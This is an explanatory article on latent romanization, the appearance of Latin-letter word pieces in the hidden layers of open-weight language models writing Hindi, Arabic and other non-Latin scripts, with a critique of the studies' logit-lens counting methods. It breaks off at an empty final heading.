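# Romanized forms as intermediate representations in language models that write non-Latin scripts

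## What are romanization, tokens and the logit lens?

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. To choose each piece, it runs lists of numbers through several dozen layers of computation, and normally only the last layer's result becomes text. Researchers can also decode the results of earlier layers, which gives some indication of the form a word takes inside the model before the model writes it. When the word is in Hindi, Georgian or another language with a non-Latin script, the later layers sometimes produce pieces of it in Latin letters shortly before the native spelling appears. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) named this effect latent romanization in *RomanLens*.

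The effect is relevant to a wider dispute over whether models trained mostly on English text also work internally in English when writing in other languages. Decoding an inner layer requires access to a model's parameters, so the experiments use models with public parameters (open-weight models), such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

### Language and script

A script is a writing system, such as Latin, Cyrillic or Devanagari, and one language can be written in several. The Hindi for "how are you?" is आप कैसे हैं in Devanagari, the native script of Hindi, and *aap kaise hain* in Latin letters. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) uses this sentence to show that the Latin version is not English, because its vocabulary and grammar are still Hindi. An English speaker could read it aloud, roughly, without understanding it.

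Transliteration rewrites text in another script without changing the language. Romanization is transliteration into Latin letters, and *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely used kind. Translation changes the language but may keep the script, as when an English sentence is translated into French.

Serbian is especially well suited to experiments on script because its speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin in daily life, and every Cyrillic letter has a fixed Latin counterpart. For example, књига ("book") always becomes *knjiga*. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, chose Serbian because a program can convert a sentence from one script to the other and back without loss, so an experimenter can change the script while keeping the wording and meaning constant.

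Hindi has no such fixed correspondence with Latin letters. Benton, Gutkin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification*, list four spellings of a Hindi word meaning "complete", namely *sampoorn*, *samporan*, *sampuran* and *sumpoorn*. Urdu speakers use the same four spellings for the same word, although Urdu's native script is Perso-Arabic and Hindi's is Devanagari. Romanized Arabic, or Arabizi, adds numerals for sounds that English and French lack, such as 7 for the letter ح. Its spelling is equally inconsistent. Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, give *7abibi* and *7bibi* among the forms of "my love", and *matar* as a spelling of both "airport" and "rain", which are spelled differently in Arabic script. Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre (2026), in *Scripts Through Time*, consider this loss of information particularly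 serious for Chinese, whose characters distinguish meanings that a phonetic spelling does not.

Because a Hindi word can be romanized in more than one way, an experimenter who searches a model's hidden layers for romanized forms of the word must first decide which spellings to count.

### Romanized text in daily use and in training data

Romanized writing is common in several of these languages. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) examined WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and caregivers sent to a maternal health organization in India. In the sample, 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu messages were romanized, but Marathi messages were more often in Devanagari (253) than in Latin letters (165). For Arabic, Keleg and colleagues surveyed 189 speakers, recruited largely through social media and research mailing lists. In the five countries with enough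 responses to compare, more people reported that their use of Arabizi (romanized Arabic) had fallen than that it had grown, though a fair number still relied on it. The researchers do not claim that their sample represents those populations.

Language models learn from large collections of web text, which include some romanized text, though probably less than its everyday use would suggest. Corpus builders commonly run an automatic language identifier and discard text that it cannot identify with confidence. Romanized Hindi is especially likely to be discarded because it looks so much like romanized Urdu. Even so, Benton and colleagues counted 22.6 million romanized Hindi sentences in the "noisy" part of MADLAD-400, a multilingual web corpus, and 1.2 million in its "clean" part. The corpus had no romanized Marathi, Nepali or Punjabi.

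Some developers now deliberately supply the missing romanized text. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes using a model to translate English documents into twelve Indic languages in their native scripts, then converting some of the translations into Latin letters. So when a model's inner layers produce part of *darwaza*, the romanized Hindi for "door", that spelling may well have appeared in its training text. How often it appeared is hard to establish because developers seldom publish that text.

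### From text to tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Each token is a unit from a fixed vocabulary and can be a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) explains how this method builds the vocabulary. It starts with text as a string of bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Frequent strings become single tokens, while rare ones stay split into several. When the text used to build the vocabulary is mostly English, English words tend to become single tokens.

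Scripts differ in how many bytes they need per character. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, a plain Latin letter takes one byte. According to *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026), Cyrillic, Greek, Arabic and Hebrew letters generally take two, and Devanagari, Tamil, Georgian and Chinese characters take three. The Hindi word आप ("you") therefore has two characters but six bytes, whereas *aap* has three letters and three bytes. If a tokenizer's training text contained too little of a script, the tokenizer may lack the merges that join the three bytes of a character. Each character then takes three tokens, and each token is only part of a character, so it doesn't represent a letter or a sound by itself.

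Shravan distinguishes three ways tokenizers handle the scripts of India. With byte fallback, a character takes three or more tokens. With subword tokenization, a whole word takes roughly two or three. In the third and most favourable case, a common word takes one or two. One 37-character sentence in Odia takes 99 tokens with Mistral's Tekken tokenizer, which has no Odia-script tokens, but 21 with Shravan's own tokenizer, whose vocabulary is about the same size.

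Which case applies depends on the tokenizer, not the language. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran three recent tokenizers on the same text samples and measured the share of tokens that were fallback bytes, which are fragments of characters absent from the vocabulary.

| Language (web text) | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
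| Russian | 0.003% | 0.004% | 0.033% |
| Arabic | 0.21% | 0.14% | 22.5% |
| Chinese | 0.44% | 0.79% | 2.16% |
| Hindi | 0.12% | 4.76% | 8.41% |
| Georgian | 0.64% | 45.1% | 51.8% |
| Amharic | 45.1% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

The MiniMax tokenizer splits Arabic text mostly into readable units and Georgian text largely into fragments. A result about "non-Latin scripts" in one model may therefore not hold for another model whose vocabulary covers different scripts.

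The relative length of native and romanized text also depends on the tokenizer. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) found that Hindi needs 4.78 times as many tokens as English for the same content on GPT-4's tokenizer, but only 1.57 times as many on GPT-4o's. They also compared Hindi sentences in Devanagari with human romanizations of the same sentences. The romanized version took 0.40 times as many tokens as the Devanagari on GPT-4's tokenizer, 1.08 times as many on GPT-4o's, and 1.76 times as many on that of Sarvam-1, a model for Indian languages.

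Two spellings of a word may also have no tokens in common. Karne reports that in the Gemma models, the Cyrillic and Latin versions of a Serbian sentence become entirely different token sequences. A model can connect књига and *knjiga*, two spellings of the same word, only through what it learned in training.

### Hidden states and the output step

Once the text is in tokens, the model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. The layers then revise the vector at every position. The hidden state is the vector for one position after a given layer, and its length stays the same throughout. In the notation of Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, slightly simplified, layer *k* performs the update

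hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + fₖ

where fₖ is a vector that the layer computes from the states at the current position and all earlier ones. Each layer adds to what is already there instead of replacing it. The smallest Llama-2 model has 32 such layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

After the last layer the model must turn a hidden state h into a prediction. It does so with the output step

p = softmax(U h)

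U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary (32,000 in Llama-2). Multiplying U by h gives every token a score, or logit, which is higher the more closely h aligns with that token's row. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and sum to one. In Llama models, h is the hidden state after root-mean-square normalization, which rescales it to a standard length.

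The model picks a token from p, appends it to the text and starts again. A Hindi word of five tokens therefore takes five generation steps, and each step runs through every layer.

### The logit lens

Since the hidden state has the same length after every layer, nothing prevents an experimenter from applying the output step too early. This is the logit lens:

pₖ = softmax(U hₖ)

The logit lens treats the state after layer *k* as if it were the final one and lists the tokens the model would then predict. It requires no further training. Repeating it for every layer and generation step produces a grid of predictions that shows how a word forms.

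Logit lens readings need careful interpretation. In the first half of Llama-2's layers, Wendler and colleagues found probabilities spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, so the lens shows nothing intelligible there, even though the model is clearly computing something. Tokenization also limits the lens. Gurgurov and colleagues illustrate their work with Llama-2 because its tokenizer keeps Devanagari characters whole, whereas Llama-3's splits them into bytes, which fills the lens output with fragments.

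The logit lens can return only tokens. If a hidden state encoded the idea of a door without its spelling in any language, the lens would still rank the vocabulary, and some token would come first. A reading of "door" at layer 20 could therefore come from an English word in the model or from a more abstract state that happens to lie near the English token.

The tuned lens refines the logit lens by training an extra transformation for each layer so that the early readings better approximate the final output. Wendler and colleagues and Saji and colleagues both decided against it because the transformation could learn to convert an English or romanized intermediate state directly into the final native word, hiding the intermediate form they wanted to observe.

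### Patching, steering and sparse features

The logit lens shows what information an experimenter can decode from a hidden state, but not whether the model uses that information. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it by copying internal activations from one run into another. In an example from Saji and colleagues, one prompt asks the model to translate "elephant" into Italian and another asks it to translate "sun" into Hindi. If copying the hidden states for "elephant" into the second run makes the model write the Hindi word for "elephant", those states carried the concept and the output depended on it.

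A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the hidden states to make the output more likely to have some property. Gurgurov and colleagues made one for script by averaging a layer's hidden states over romanized sentences, subtracting the average over the same sentences in native script, and scaling the difference to length one. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model writes should move the output towards Latin letters, and subtracting it should do the reverse.

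Sparse autoencoders let researchers compare hidden states without changing them. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that breaks a hidden state into a few active directions, or features, from a large set (65,536 in Karne's experiments on Gemma). If the Cyrillic and Latin versions of a sentence activate many of the same features, the model represents them similarly, at least as far as these features capture what the hidden state contains.

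### English words and Latin letters

Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-2 and saw English words in intermediate layers before the model produced the correct word in another language. Saji and colleagues later used the same method and saw romanized words. The earlier observation is ambiguous because English uses Latin letters. If "flower" appears before the Chinese 花, the model may be favouring English, favouring Latin script in any language, or representing a meaning that belongs to no language and is merely closest to the tokens most common in its training. *Phool*, the romanized Hindi for "flower", is less ambiguous in one respect, since it is in Latin letters but is not English. But a model could produce *phool* in one layer and "flower" in another, and the logit lens would not show whether it needed either word to write फूल.

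## What do the hidden layers show when a model writes in a non-Latin script?

Saji and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B a prompt that labels *porte* ("door") as French and ends with the Devanagari label for Hindi, so the natural continuation is the Hindi translation. The model wrote दरवाज़ा (*darwaza*), and the researchers used the logit lens to decode the hidden states that produced each piece of the word.

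### From *porte* to *darwaza*

In the resulting grid, each column is a generation step, each row is a layer, and each cell holds the top-ranked token for that layer and step.

Between layers 20 and 29, some cells hold pieces of the Hindi word in Latin letters. The lens gives *w* for वा (*wa*), *aza* and *azz* for parts of the ending, and *a* or *eh* for the vowel sign ा. It also gives *j*, which fits the Hindi spelling because Devanagari writes *z* as the letter for *j* with a dot beneath it. In later layers, Devanagari characters replace the Latin ones. The pieces containing *w*, *z* or *j* cannot come from the French *porte* or the English "door", because neither word has those letters.

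Other cells in the same layers hold no romanized tokens. Saji and colleagues say the romanized tokens appear intermittently and are more prominent towards the end of the word than at its beginning. They call layers 20 to 29 "middle-to-top", which is fair for a 32-layer model, since the range starts about five-eighths of the way up and stops just short of the output.

### The same experiment in Arabic

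Llama-2 13B, which has 40 layers, shows more clearly what comes before the romanized pieces when it translates *porte* into Arabic. The Arabic word is باب, romanized as *bab*, and the model writes it in four steps, first a space and then each of the three letters. The table lists the top-ranked token at each step in the upper layers of the grid that Saji and colleagues published.

| Layer | Writing the space | Writing the first ب (*b*) | Writing ا (*a*) | Writing the last ب (*b*) |
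|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | space | ب | ا | ب |
| 37 | space | door | ā | ب |
| 36 | Bab | door | ab | abs |
| 35 | door | door | ab | doors |
| 34 | door | door | abs | doors |
| 33 | door | door | doors | doors |
| 32 | door | door | doors | gates |

The grid starts at layer 20, and every cell from there through layer 33 holds "door", "gate" or one of their plurals. The prompt gave the word in French, so the model supplied the English words itself. Pieces of the Arabic word in Latin letters appear only between layers 34 and 37, and Arabic letters appear almost immediately afterward.

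The order "English, then romanized, then native" describes some steps of this word but not others. The letter ا has the longest romanized run, at four layers, counting *abs* despite its stray *s*. The first ب has no romanized layer, and the lens goes directly from "door" at layer 37 to the Arabic letter at layer 38. *Bab*, the only complete romanization in the grid, appears at a single layer, at a step where the model then writes a space.

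In the caption to this grid, Saji and colleagues place the romanized tokens at layers 20 to 29, but the grid shows only English there. In the paper's discussion, they put romanized tokens in the last six or seven layers, which agrees with the grid. In a 40-layer model, those are the layers from about 33 up, so "middle layers", a common phrase in summaries of this work, fits the English readings much better than the romanized ones.

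Saji and colleagues also inspected one example from each of four more languages that they did not include in their measurements. When Llama-2 13B translated "love" into Greek (αγάπη, *agape*), the lens showed *ga*, *ape*, *pe* and *e*. For the Ukrainian добро (*dobro*, "good") it showed *bro*, and for the Hebrew זמן (*zman*, "time") it showed *man* and *an*. For Gemma-2 9B translating "music" into Amharic (*muzika*), it showed *muzy* and *z*. Several of these pieces are also English words, but reading them as English makes little sense in context, because there would be no reason for *ape* to appear if the model were preparing to write "love" in English. Most of the pieces also come from the middle or end of their words, as in the Hindi example. The captions again give layers 20 to 29 for the Greek, Ukrainian and Hebrew words, but given the Arabic case, that range is best treated as approximate.

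### How the researchers counted romanized tokens

A researcher can usually find a word that illustrates an effect well. To estimate how common this one is, Saji and colleagues ran more than 100 words per language through three tasks:

- In translation, the prompt gives five words with their translations and then a sixth word to translate.
- In repetition, the prompt shows five words in the target language, each written twice, and then a sixth word written once.
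- In the cloze task, the prompt gives two sentences with a missing word and its answer, then a third sentence to complete. One Hindi sentence describes something that people often give as a gift and that grows in gardens; the answer is फूल (*phool*, "flower").

The researchers studied Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Georgian and Chinese. They took words from the list that Wendler and colleagues had used in their study of English in Llama-2, translated them with Llama 3.3 70B, and checked the translations by hand.

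The researchers then needed Latin spellings to search for. For the five Indian languages, they tried two romanization schemes and kept IndicXlit, a program trained on pairs of native-script and romanized words, because its output resembles what speakers commonly type. For Chinese and Georgian, they used standard conversion software.

The models were Gemma-2 9B in its base and instruction-tuned versions, Llama-2 7B and 13B, and Mistral-7B. Only the instruction-tuned Gemma has translation results for all seven languages. The base Gemma and the two Llama models have results for only the Indian languages, and Mistral has results for Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Georgian and Chinese.

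For each word, the researchers fed the model the correct answer piece by piece, so that every run followed the intended word. They applied the lens at each step and looked for pieces of the romanized spelling, with a different list of pieces depending on the position in the word. Take *phool*:

- At the first step, the list contains the beginnings of the word (*p*, *ph*, *pho*, *phoo*, *phool*), each with and without a leading space, which makes ten candidates.
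- At steps in the middle, it contains every unbroken stretch of letters, such as *hoo* or *ol*. There are 14 different ones.
- At the last step, it contains the five endings: *l*, *ol*, *ool*, *hool* and *phool*.

Only candidates that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary count. A step is a hit at a given layer if at least one of them has a probability above 0.1 there. Saji and colleagues compared thresholds of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, and chose 0.1 as the best compromise between false hits and missed ones.

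They also discarded words whose romanized candidates overlap with the English ones. For example, they excluded "rope" because the Hindi word is *rassi*, and a lone *r* could begin either word. The count would also leave out the best-known illustration of latent romanization, *darwaza* ("door"), at least at the first step, because both words begin with *d*.

The search covers only the last ten layers, where the researchers had seen legible romanized pieces in the grids. For Llama-2 7B, that window starts after layer 21 and misses the lowest layers at which pieces of *darwaza* appeared. The results therefore describe how romanized tokens appear and disappear near the output, but do not cover the first two-thirds of any of these models.

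### The latent fraction

The main measure is the latent fraction, which has a separate value for each layer. For layer *k*, step *t* and word *i*, let

rᵢₜ(k) = 1 if any romanized candidate has a probability above 0.1, and 0 otherwise.

If there are N words and word *i* takes Tᵢ steps, the latent fraction at layer *k* is

F(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ rᵢₜ(k)

The inner sum counts the hits within a word, and dividing by Tᵢ gives the share of that word's steps that are hits. The outer sum averages these shares over all words.

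Suppose there are only two words. The first takes four steps, two of which have hits at layer 36, so its share is 0.5. The second has no hits, so its share is 0. The latent fraction is (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25. Each word has equal weight, so the length of the second word makes no difference. If it took twelve steps, only two of the sixteen steps overall (12.5%) would be hits, but the latent fraction would still be 0.25.

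The condition depends on the probability of the single most probable candidate, not the candidates' combined probability. If *ph* and *phool* each had a probability of 0.08, the step would score 0, even though romanized pieces held 16% of the probability between them. A score of 0 therefore does not rule out romanization. Romanized pieces may have been present below the threshold, or the most probable spelling may have been a Latin one that IndicXlit did not produce. In the *darwaza* grid, for instance, *azz*, *eh* and *j* look like romanized Hindi to a human reader, but none is a substring of "darwaza".

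A latent fraction also hides variation in which layer shows the effect. If ten words each had one romanized token at their last step, each at a different one of the ten layers, the latent fraction for that step would be only 0.1 at every layer, even though all ten words showed the effect somewhere. Saji and colleagues therefore also report the share of words with a romanized token at any of the ten layers at the last step, and use it to compare the three tasks.

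### How often romanized tokens appear

When the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B translated from English into seven languages, latent romanization appeared in all but Chinese, the only one with a logographic script. In the other six, the latent fraction tended to rise shortly before the last layers.

Saji and colleagues then separated the first and last steps of each word. The latent fraction lay between 0 and 0.01 at the first step, but in most languages it ranged from 0 to about 0.2 at the last. Even where the effect was strongest, roughly four words in five had no romanized token above the threshold at any given layer. The researchers write in the abstract that intermediate layers "frequently" represent words in romanized form, but in the introduction they write "occasionally", which fits these numbers better.

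A longer list of candidates does not explain the large gap between the first and last steps. *Phool* has ten candidates at the first step and five at the last, so chance alone should favour the first. Saji and colleagues suggest that the model has more to determine at the first step, when it must select which word to write. By the last step the word is nearly certain, and the model may reach its prediction a few layers before those that produce native script. Their measurements fit this explanation but do not test it.

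Repetition produced the most hits of the three tasks. This is surprising if romanization is a stage between meaning and spelling, because a model could repeat फूल by copying the Devanagari characters from the prompt, without retrieving the word's meaning. Saji and colleagues explain the result the same way as the gap between steps: repetition is easy, so the model may compute its answer early and keep it in romanized form until the last layers convert it.

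The repetition result also rules out one possible source of the Latin letters. In translation, the prompt contains French or English words, and some of their spelling might carry over into the hidden states. Saji and colleagues' sample repetition prompt for Hindi contains no Latin letters, only the label for Hindi and a series of words, all in Devanagari. Romanized pieces that appear during such a task must come from what the model learned in training.

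### Where English comes in

The latent fraction measures only romanized tokens. To track English and the target language together, Saji and colleagues summed the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the right word or one of its synonyms. For the English answer "fast", with "swift" as its synonym, they would add the probabilities of 18 tokens: *f*, *fa*, *fas*, *fast*, the five beginnings of *swift*, and the same nine strings with a leading space.

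In translations from French, the English total rose in the middle layers and stayed high until the final few, where the target language gradually replaced it. Wendler and colleagues had found the same sequence in Llama-2. The Arabic grid shows this pattern, with "door" ranked first through most of the upper half of the model.

However, these curves cover only the first token of each word, where latent romanization is almost absent. The count of romanized tokens rises towards the end of a word and doesn't include English. The averages therefore show that English comes before native script at the first step, and that romanized pieces come shortly before native script at later steps. Only individual grids, such as the Arabic one, show the full sequence of English, romanized and native forms within one step. The sequence is clear in the Arabic grid's column for ا, but neither paper measures how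 often it occurs.

### Translation into romanized script

In all the experiments described so far, the model wrote in native script. Saji and colleagues also asked models to write the translation in Latin letters, and compared the layers at which the first piece of the answer appeared for the two scripts.

One pair of grids shows Gemma-2 9B translating the French word for "flower" into Malayalam. When the examples in the prompt called for romanized output, the lens showed *push*, the beginning of *pushpam*, and *poo*, another Malayalam word for "flower". When they called for native script, it showed the Malayalam letter for *pa*. The romanized pieces appeared one or two layers earlier than the Malayalam letter.

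Averaged over many words, romanized tokens show a similar lead. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, which has 42 layers, native-script tokens for Malayalam and Tamil began to emerge at about layer 40, and romanized tokens one or two layers earlier. Saji and colleagues report the same pattern for Telugu, Gujarati and Hindi, for the base version of Gemma-2 9B, and for Llama-2 13B on the three languages they plot (Hindi, Malayalam and Tamil). The native-script curves climb more steeply than the romanized ones.

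Saji and colleagues take this as a sign that romanization lets the model progress faster towards forms specific to the target language. The lead is small, one or two layers in 42, but it recurs across languages and models. Its implications for latent romanization are less certain, because the prompt requested the Latin spelling and the model has no native spelling to produce afterwards. If *push* appears early when the model writes *pushpam*, that does not show that the model passes through *push* when it writes the word in Malayalam script. The measurement also concerns the first token, and when the output is in native script, a romanized token exceeds the threshold at that step for at most about one word in a hundred. The earlier emergence suggests that these models reach Latin-letter forms more quickly, but they could still write native script without using those forms.

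### Transliteration between non-Latin scripts

When translating, a model must both find a word in another language and spell it in another script. Gurgurov and colleagues, including Saji, isolated the change of script by asking models to transliterate words from one non-Latin script into another.

In the main illustration, Llama-2 13B transliterates the Malayalam word for "tiger" (*kaduva* in Latin letters) into Devanagari. Neither the input nor the requested output is in Latin script, yet between layers 20 and 40 the lens shows *ka*, *adu* and *va* before the corresponding Devanagari characters. In a second example, which transliterates the Hindi word for "rain" (*barish*) from Devanagari into Cyrillic as бариш, the lens shows *bar* and *ari* in the intermediate layers.

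Gurgurov and colleagues reused the word list from the 2025 study and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write each word in the target scripts. Each prompt gave five worked examples and then the word to convert. One set of runs started from Malayalam, with Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic and Greek as targets. The other started from Greek, with Gujarati replacing Greek as a target. They tested five models on about 130 words: Llama-2 13B, Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, and Aya-Expanse 8B and 32B, which were built for multilingual use.

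When Llama-3.1 8B converted Malayalam words into five target scripts, romanized tokens appeared in the upper layers for all five. The pattern was the same in the other models and with Greek as the source. Gurgurov and colleagues report that the fraction of latent romanization was consistently higher than in the 2025 translation, repetition and cloze tasks.

The comparison is limited, partly because the two studies share only one model, Llama-2 13B. Both studies search the last ten layers, which are nearly a third of Llama-3.1 8B but only an eighth of the 80-layer Llama-3.1 70B. Llama-3.1 also splits Devanagari into bytes, so its generation steps do not line up with letters as Llama-2's do, and shares of steps are not quite comparable between the two models.

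The higher numbers probably don't come from a change in the counting rule. In their main text, Gurgurov and colleagues require the romanized token to rank first and exceed 0.1, but the formula in their appendix repeats the 2025 rule, which doesn't require the token to rank first. If they did apply that extra condition, it could only have lowered their results.

The experiment adds newer and larger models, including a family trained for many languages, so latent romanization is not limited to Llama-2 and Gemma-2. It also shows romanized pieces in a task that requires no translation. Gurgurov and colleagues compare this with how people can transliterate a word by sounding it out from one script and writing the sounds in another. They consider the result consistent with their hypothesis that Latin script is a shared substrate through which models convert between scripts.

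A lens reading of *ka* could reflect the word the model has just processed as easily as the spelling it is about to produce, because the Malayalam input and the Devanagari output are both *kaduva* in Latin letters. Repetition has the same ambiguity, since its input and output are identical. In both tasks the prompt already contains the sounds of the answer, and these tasks have the highest rates of romanized tokens in their respective studies. Romanized pieces are rarer in translation and the cloze task, where the model has to find the word itself. This pattern suggests that romanized tokens become visible when the model determines a word's form well before it has to spell it. Lens readings alone cannot establish causation, so Gurgurov and colleagues tested the model's control of script separately, using steering vectors and patches to individual attention heads.

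## Could the tokenizer or the counting rule produce the romanized tokens?

Saji and colleagues count a romanized token whenever a qualifying piece of the Latin spelling has a logit-lens probability above 0.1. The count depends on the model, the threshold and the list of qualifying pieces. It also depends on the tokenizer, because the lens can only return tokens in the vocabulary.

### The threshold

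Suppose at some layer a romanized piece has a logit of 6, the matching native piece has a logit of 5, and 1,000 other tokens have logits of 0. The softmax gives the romanized piece a probability of e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁵ + 1,000) = 0.26, and the native piece 0.096. Only the romanized piece exceeds the 0.1 threshold, so the layer counts as romanized even though the native piece's logit is only 1 lower.

Multiplying both logits by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged but can change which pieces pass:

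| Romanized logit | Native logit | Romanized probability | Native probability | Above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.019 | 0.012 | neither |
| 6 | 5 | 0.26 | 0.096 | romanized only |
| 9 | 7.5 | 0.74 | 0.17 | both |

The count therefore partly measures how concentrated the prediction is, which could contribute to the gap in the latent fraction between the first and last steps of a word. At the last step, the model has the rest of the word in its context, so its prediction is probably more concentrated. A romanized piece could have the same rank at both steps but be counted only at the last.

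English tokens may also lower the count at the first step, because probabilities sum to one. If "door" has a probability of 0.95, no other token can exceed 0.05. In the Arabic example, "door" ranks first as late as layer 37 when the model writes the first letter of باب.

Saji and colleagues do not explain how they told true matches from false ones when they chose 0.1. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), a study of another multilingual model, uses the same value to reduce false matches.

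Applying a threshold to each token separately does remove one kind of background noise. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) instead sums lens probabilities by script. On its English-to-Norwegian prompts, the total for Latin-script tokens starts to rise only after layer 15. Until then it is about 0.50, probably because these tokens make up much of the vocabulary. A method that sums all Latin-script probability has to allow for this baseline. But if the 0.50 is spread evenly over thousands of tokens, each one is far below the threshold of 0.1.

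### Which pieces qualify

The counting rule is loosest at middle steps, where any run of letters from the romanized word counts, not just its beginnings or endings. A single letter is enough at every step. To estimate how often a match would occur by chance, suppose the lens returned one random letter of the alphabet above the threshold at every step. For *phool* ("flower"), only *p* would match at the first step and only *l* at the last, so the chance of a match would be 1 in 26 (4%) at each. At a middle step, any of *p*, *h*, *o* and *l* would match, so the chance would be 4 in 26 (15%). For the longer *pushpam*, the chance at a middle step would be 23%.

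The substring rule could therefore make the fraction rise after the first step and inflate the average over a whole word. But on its own, it would make the fraction fall again at the last step, so it cannot explain why Saji and colleagues found more romanized tokens at the last step than at the first.

However, stray letters may not be random. If the lens tended to return *a* for any word, it would match the endings of *darwaza* and *kaduva* but not their beginnings. Most Telugu words end in a vowel, so this tendency would produce more hits at the last step in Telugu for a reason unrelated to romanization.

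The logit lens has biases of this kind in some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) compared the lens's average prediction over many positions in a text with the model's average final prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large model from the Pythia family differed by 0.0068 bits. Saji and colleagues report no such measurement for the models they studied.

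Chance is a poor explanation for matches with longer pieces. *Darwaza* contains five different three-letter stretches, and there are 17,576 possible three-letter strings, so a random string would match one of the five about once in 3,500 tries. The published grids contain *aza*, *adu*, *bar* and *ari*. But the researchers selected those grids as illustrations, and the averaged results do not separate long pieces from single letters.

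A baseline with mismatched words would measure the accidental hits. The experimenter would keep the model's run on फूल (*phool*) but search it for pieces of an unrelated word of similar length. Only hits above that baseline would count as evidence of romanization. Neither Saji and colleagues nor Gurgurov and colleagues report such a baseline.

Two of the 2025 results partly fill the gap. At the first step, the rule allows up to ten candidates for a word like *phool*, yet the hit rate is at most 0.01, so accidental matches must be rare at that step. Chinese shows no latent romanization under the same rule. Neither result gives much evidence about the middle of long words, where the candidate list is longest.

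### Overlap with English

The filter removes words whose romanized and English candidates overlap, but it can miss some overlaps at middle steps. At those steps, the romanized list contains every substring of the romanized word, while the English list contains only prefixes of the English word. *Phool* and "flower" pass the filter because no substring of *phool* is a prefix of "flower", but both words contain *o* and *l*. If the lens returned either letter as a fragment of "flower", the rule would record a romanized token. This error is probably small, since the English readings in the Arabic grid are whole words.

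The filter also removes words that Hindi has borrowed from English, such as बॉल ("ball"). These may well appear in Latin letters more often than other Hindi words in the model's training data, so the remaining sample could understate romanization as easily as overstate it.

Other studies handle ambiguous tokens differently:

- *LinguaMap* (2026) joins the decoded pieces into full words before it identifies their language, because the same piece can occur in several languages.
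- *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) does not try to separate Japanese from Chinese tokens, since the two languages share many characters. It reports only English and non-English tokens, which leaves no separate category for romanized Japanese.
- *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) multiplies the lens probabilities of all the tokens in a sequence, so one matching letter is not enough.

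Multiplying the probabilities of a word's pieces would be a stricter test, but it is hard to apply to latent romanization. To score *phool* this way, an experimenter would have to feed the model the word's earlier Latin pieces, and it would then no longer be writing Devanagari.

### When the vocabulary lacks native characters

A romanized token might also appear because the vocabulary has no better match. फूल has three characters, which UTF-8 encodes as nine bytes:

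| Character | First byte | Second byte | Third byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| फ (*ph*) | E0 | A4 | AB |
| ू (*oo*) | E0 | A5 | 82 |
| ल (*l*) | E0 | A4 | B2 |

In UTF-8, every Devanagari character begins with the byte E0, as do Tamil and Telugu characters. The second byte of a Devanagari character is always A4 or A5, so the character isn't identified until the third. If a tokenizer splits Devanagari into single bytes, two of every three correct native tokens carry little information about which letter the model is writing. At those steps, the Latin letter *l* may be the closest match in the vocabulary to a hidden state that already encodes an *l* sound.

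Splitting characters into bytes also affects the latent fraction, because it increases the share of middle steps, where the counting rule is loosest. With one token per character, one of the three steps for फूल is a middle step; with one token per byte, seven of the nine are. In the random-letter example, this would raise the expected latent fraction from 0.08 to 0.13 with no change in the model's tendency to romanize.

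This is a problem for the Llama-3.1 results because that model's tokenizer splits Devanagari into bytes. Gurgurov and colleagues still apply the same count to Llama-3.1 as to Llama-2. In their appendix, they describe the result as a "decodability signal" rather than direct causal evidence. Some of the higher fractions they found for transliteration may come from longer token sequences.

Missing characters cannot explain the Hindi example in Llama-2, where the lens returns pieces of *darwaza* even though Devanagari tokens are available. But the vocabulary could still influence what the lens returns. In the Arabic example, Llama-2 writes باب one letter at a time, yet the lens gives *ab* at the step for ا (*a*) and *Bab* at the step for the space before the word. These Latin tokens include letters the model has not yet written. If a hidden state encodes several upcoming letters, and the vocabulary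 has suitable multi-letter tokens only in Latin script, the lens will return a Latin token even if the state favours no script.

The vocabulary may also affect the finding that romanized translations emerge one or two layers before native ones. To compare them, Saji and colleagues summed the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the right word. *Pushpam* can begin with *p*, *pu*, *pus* or *push*, with or without a leading space. A native spelling has fewer possible first tokens if the tokenizer divides it into single characters. A sum over more tokens can become visible at an earlier layer even when no single token is more probable.

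Wendler and colleagues add byte tokens to the native total for Chinese and Russian, but Saji and colleagues' formula does not. Including these tokens avoids missing native spellings but can overcount them, because the first byte of 花 ("flower") is also the first byte of more than 4,000 other characters.

### Words with a token of their own

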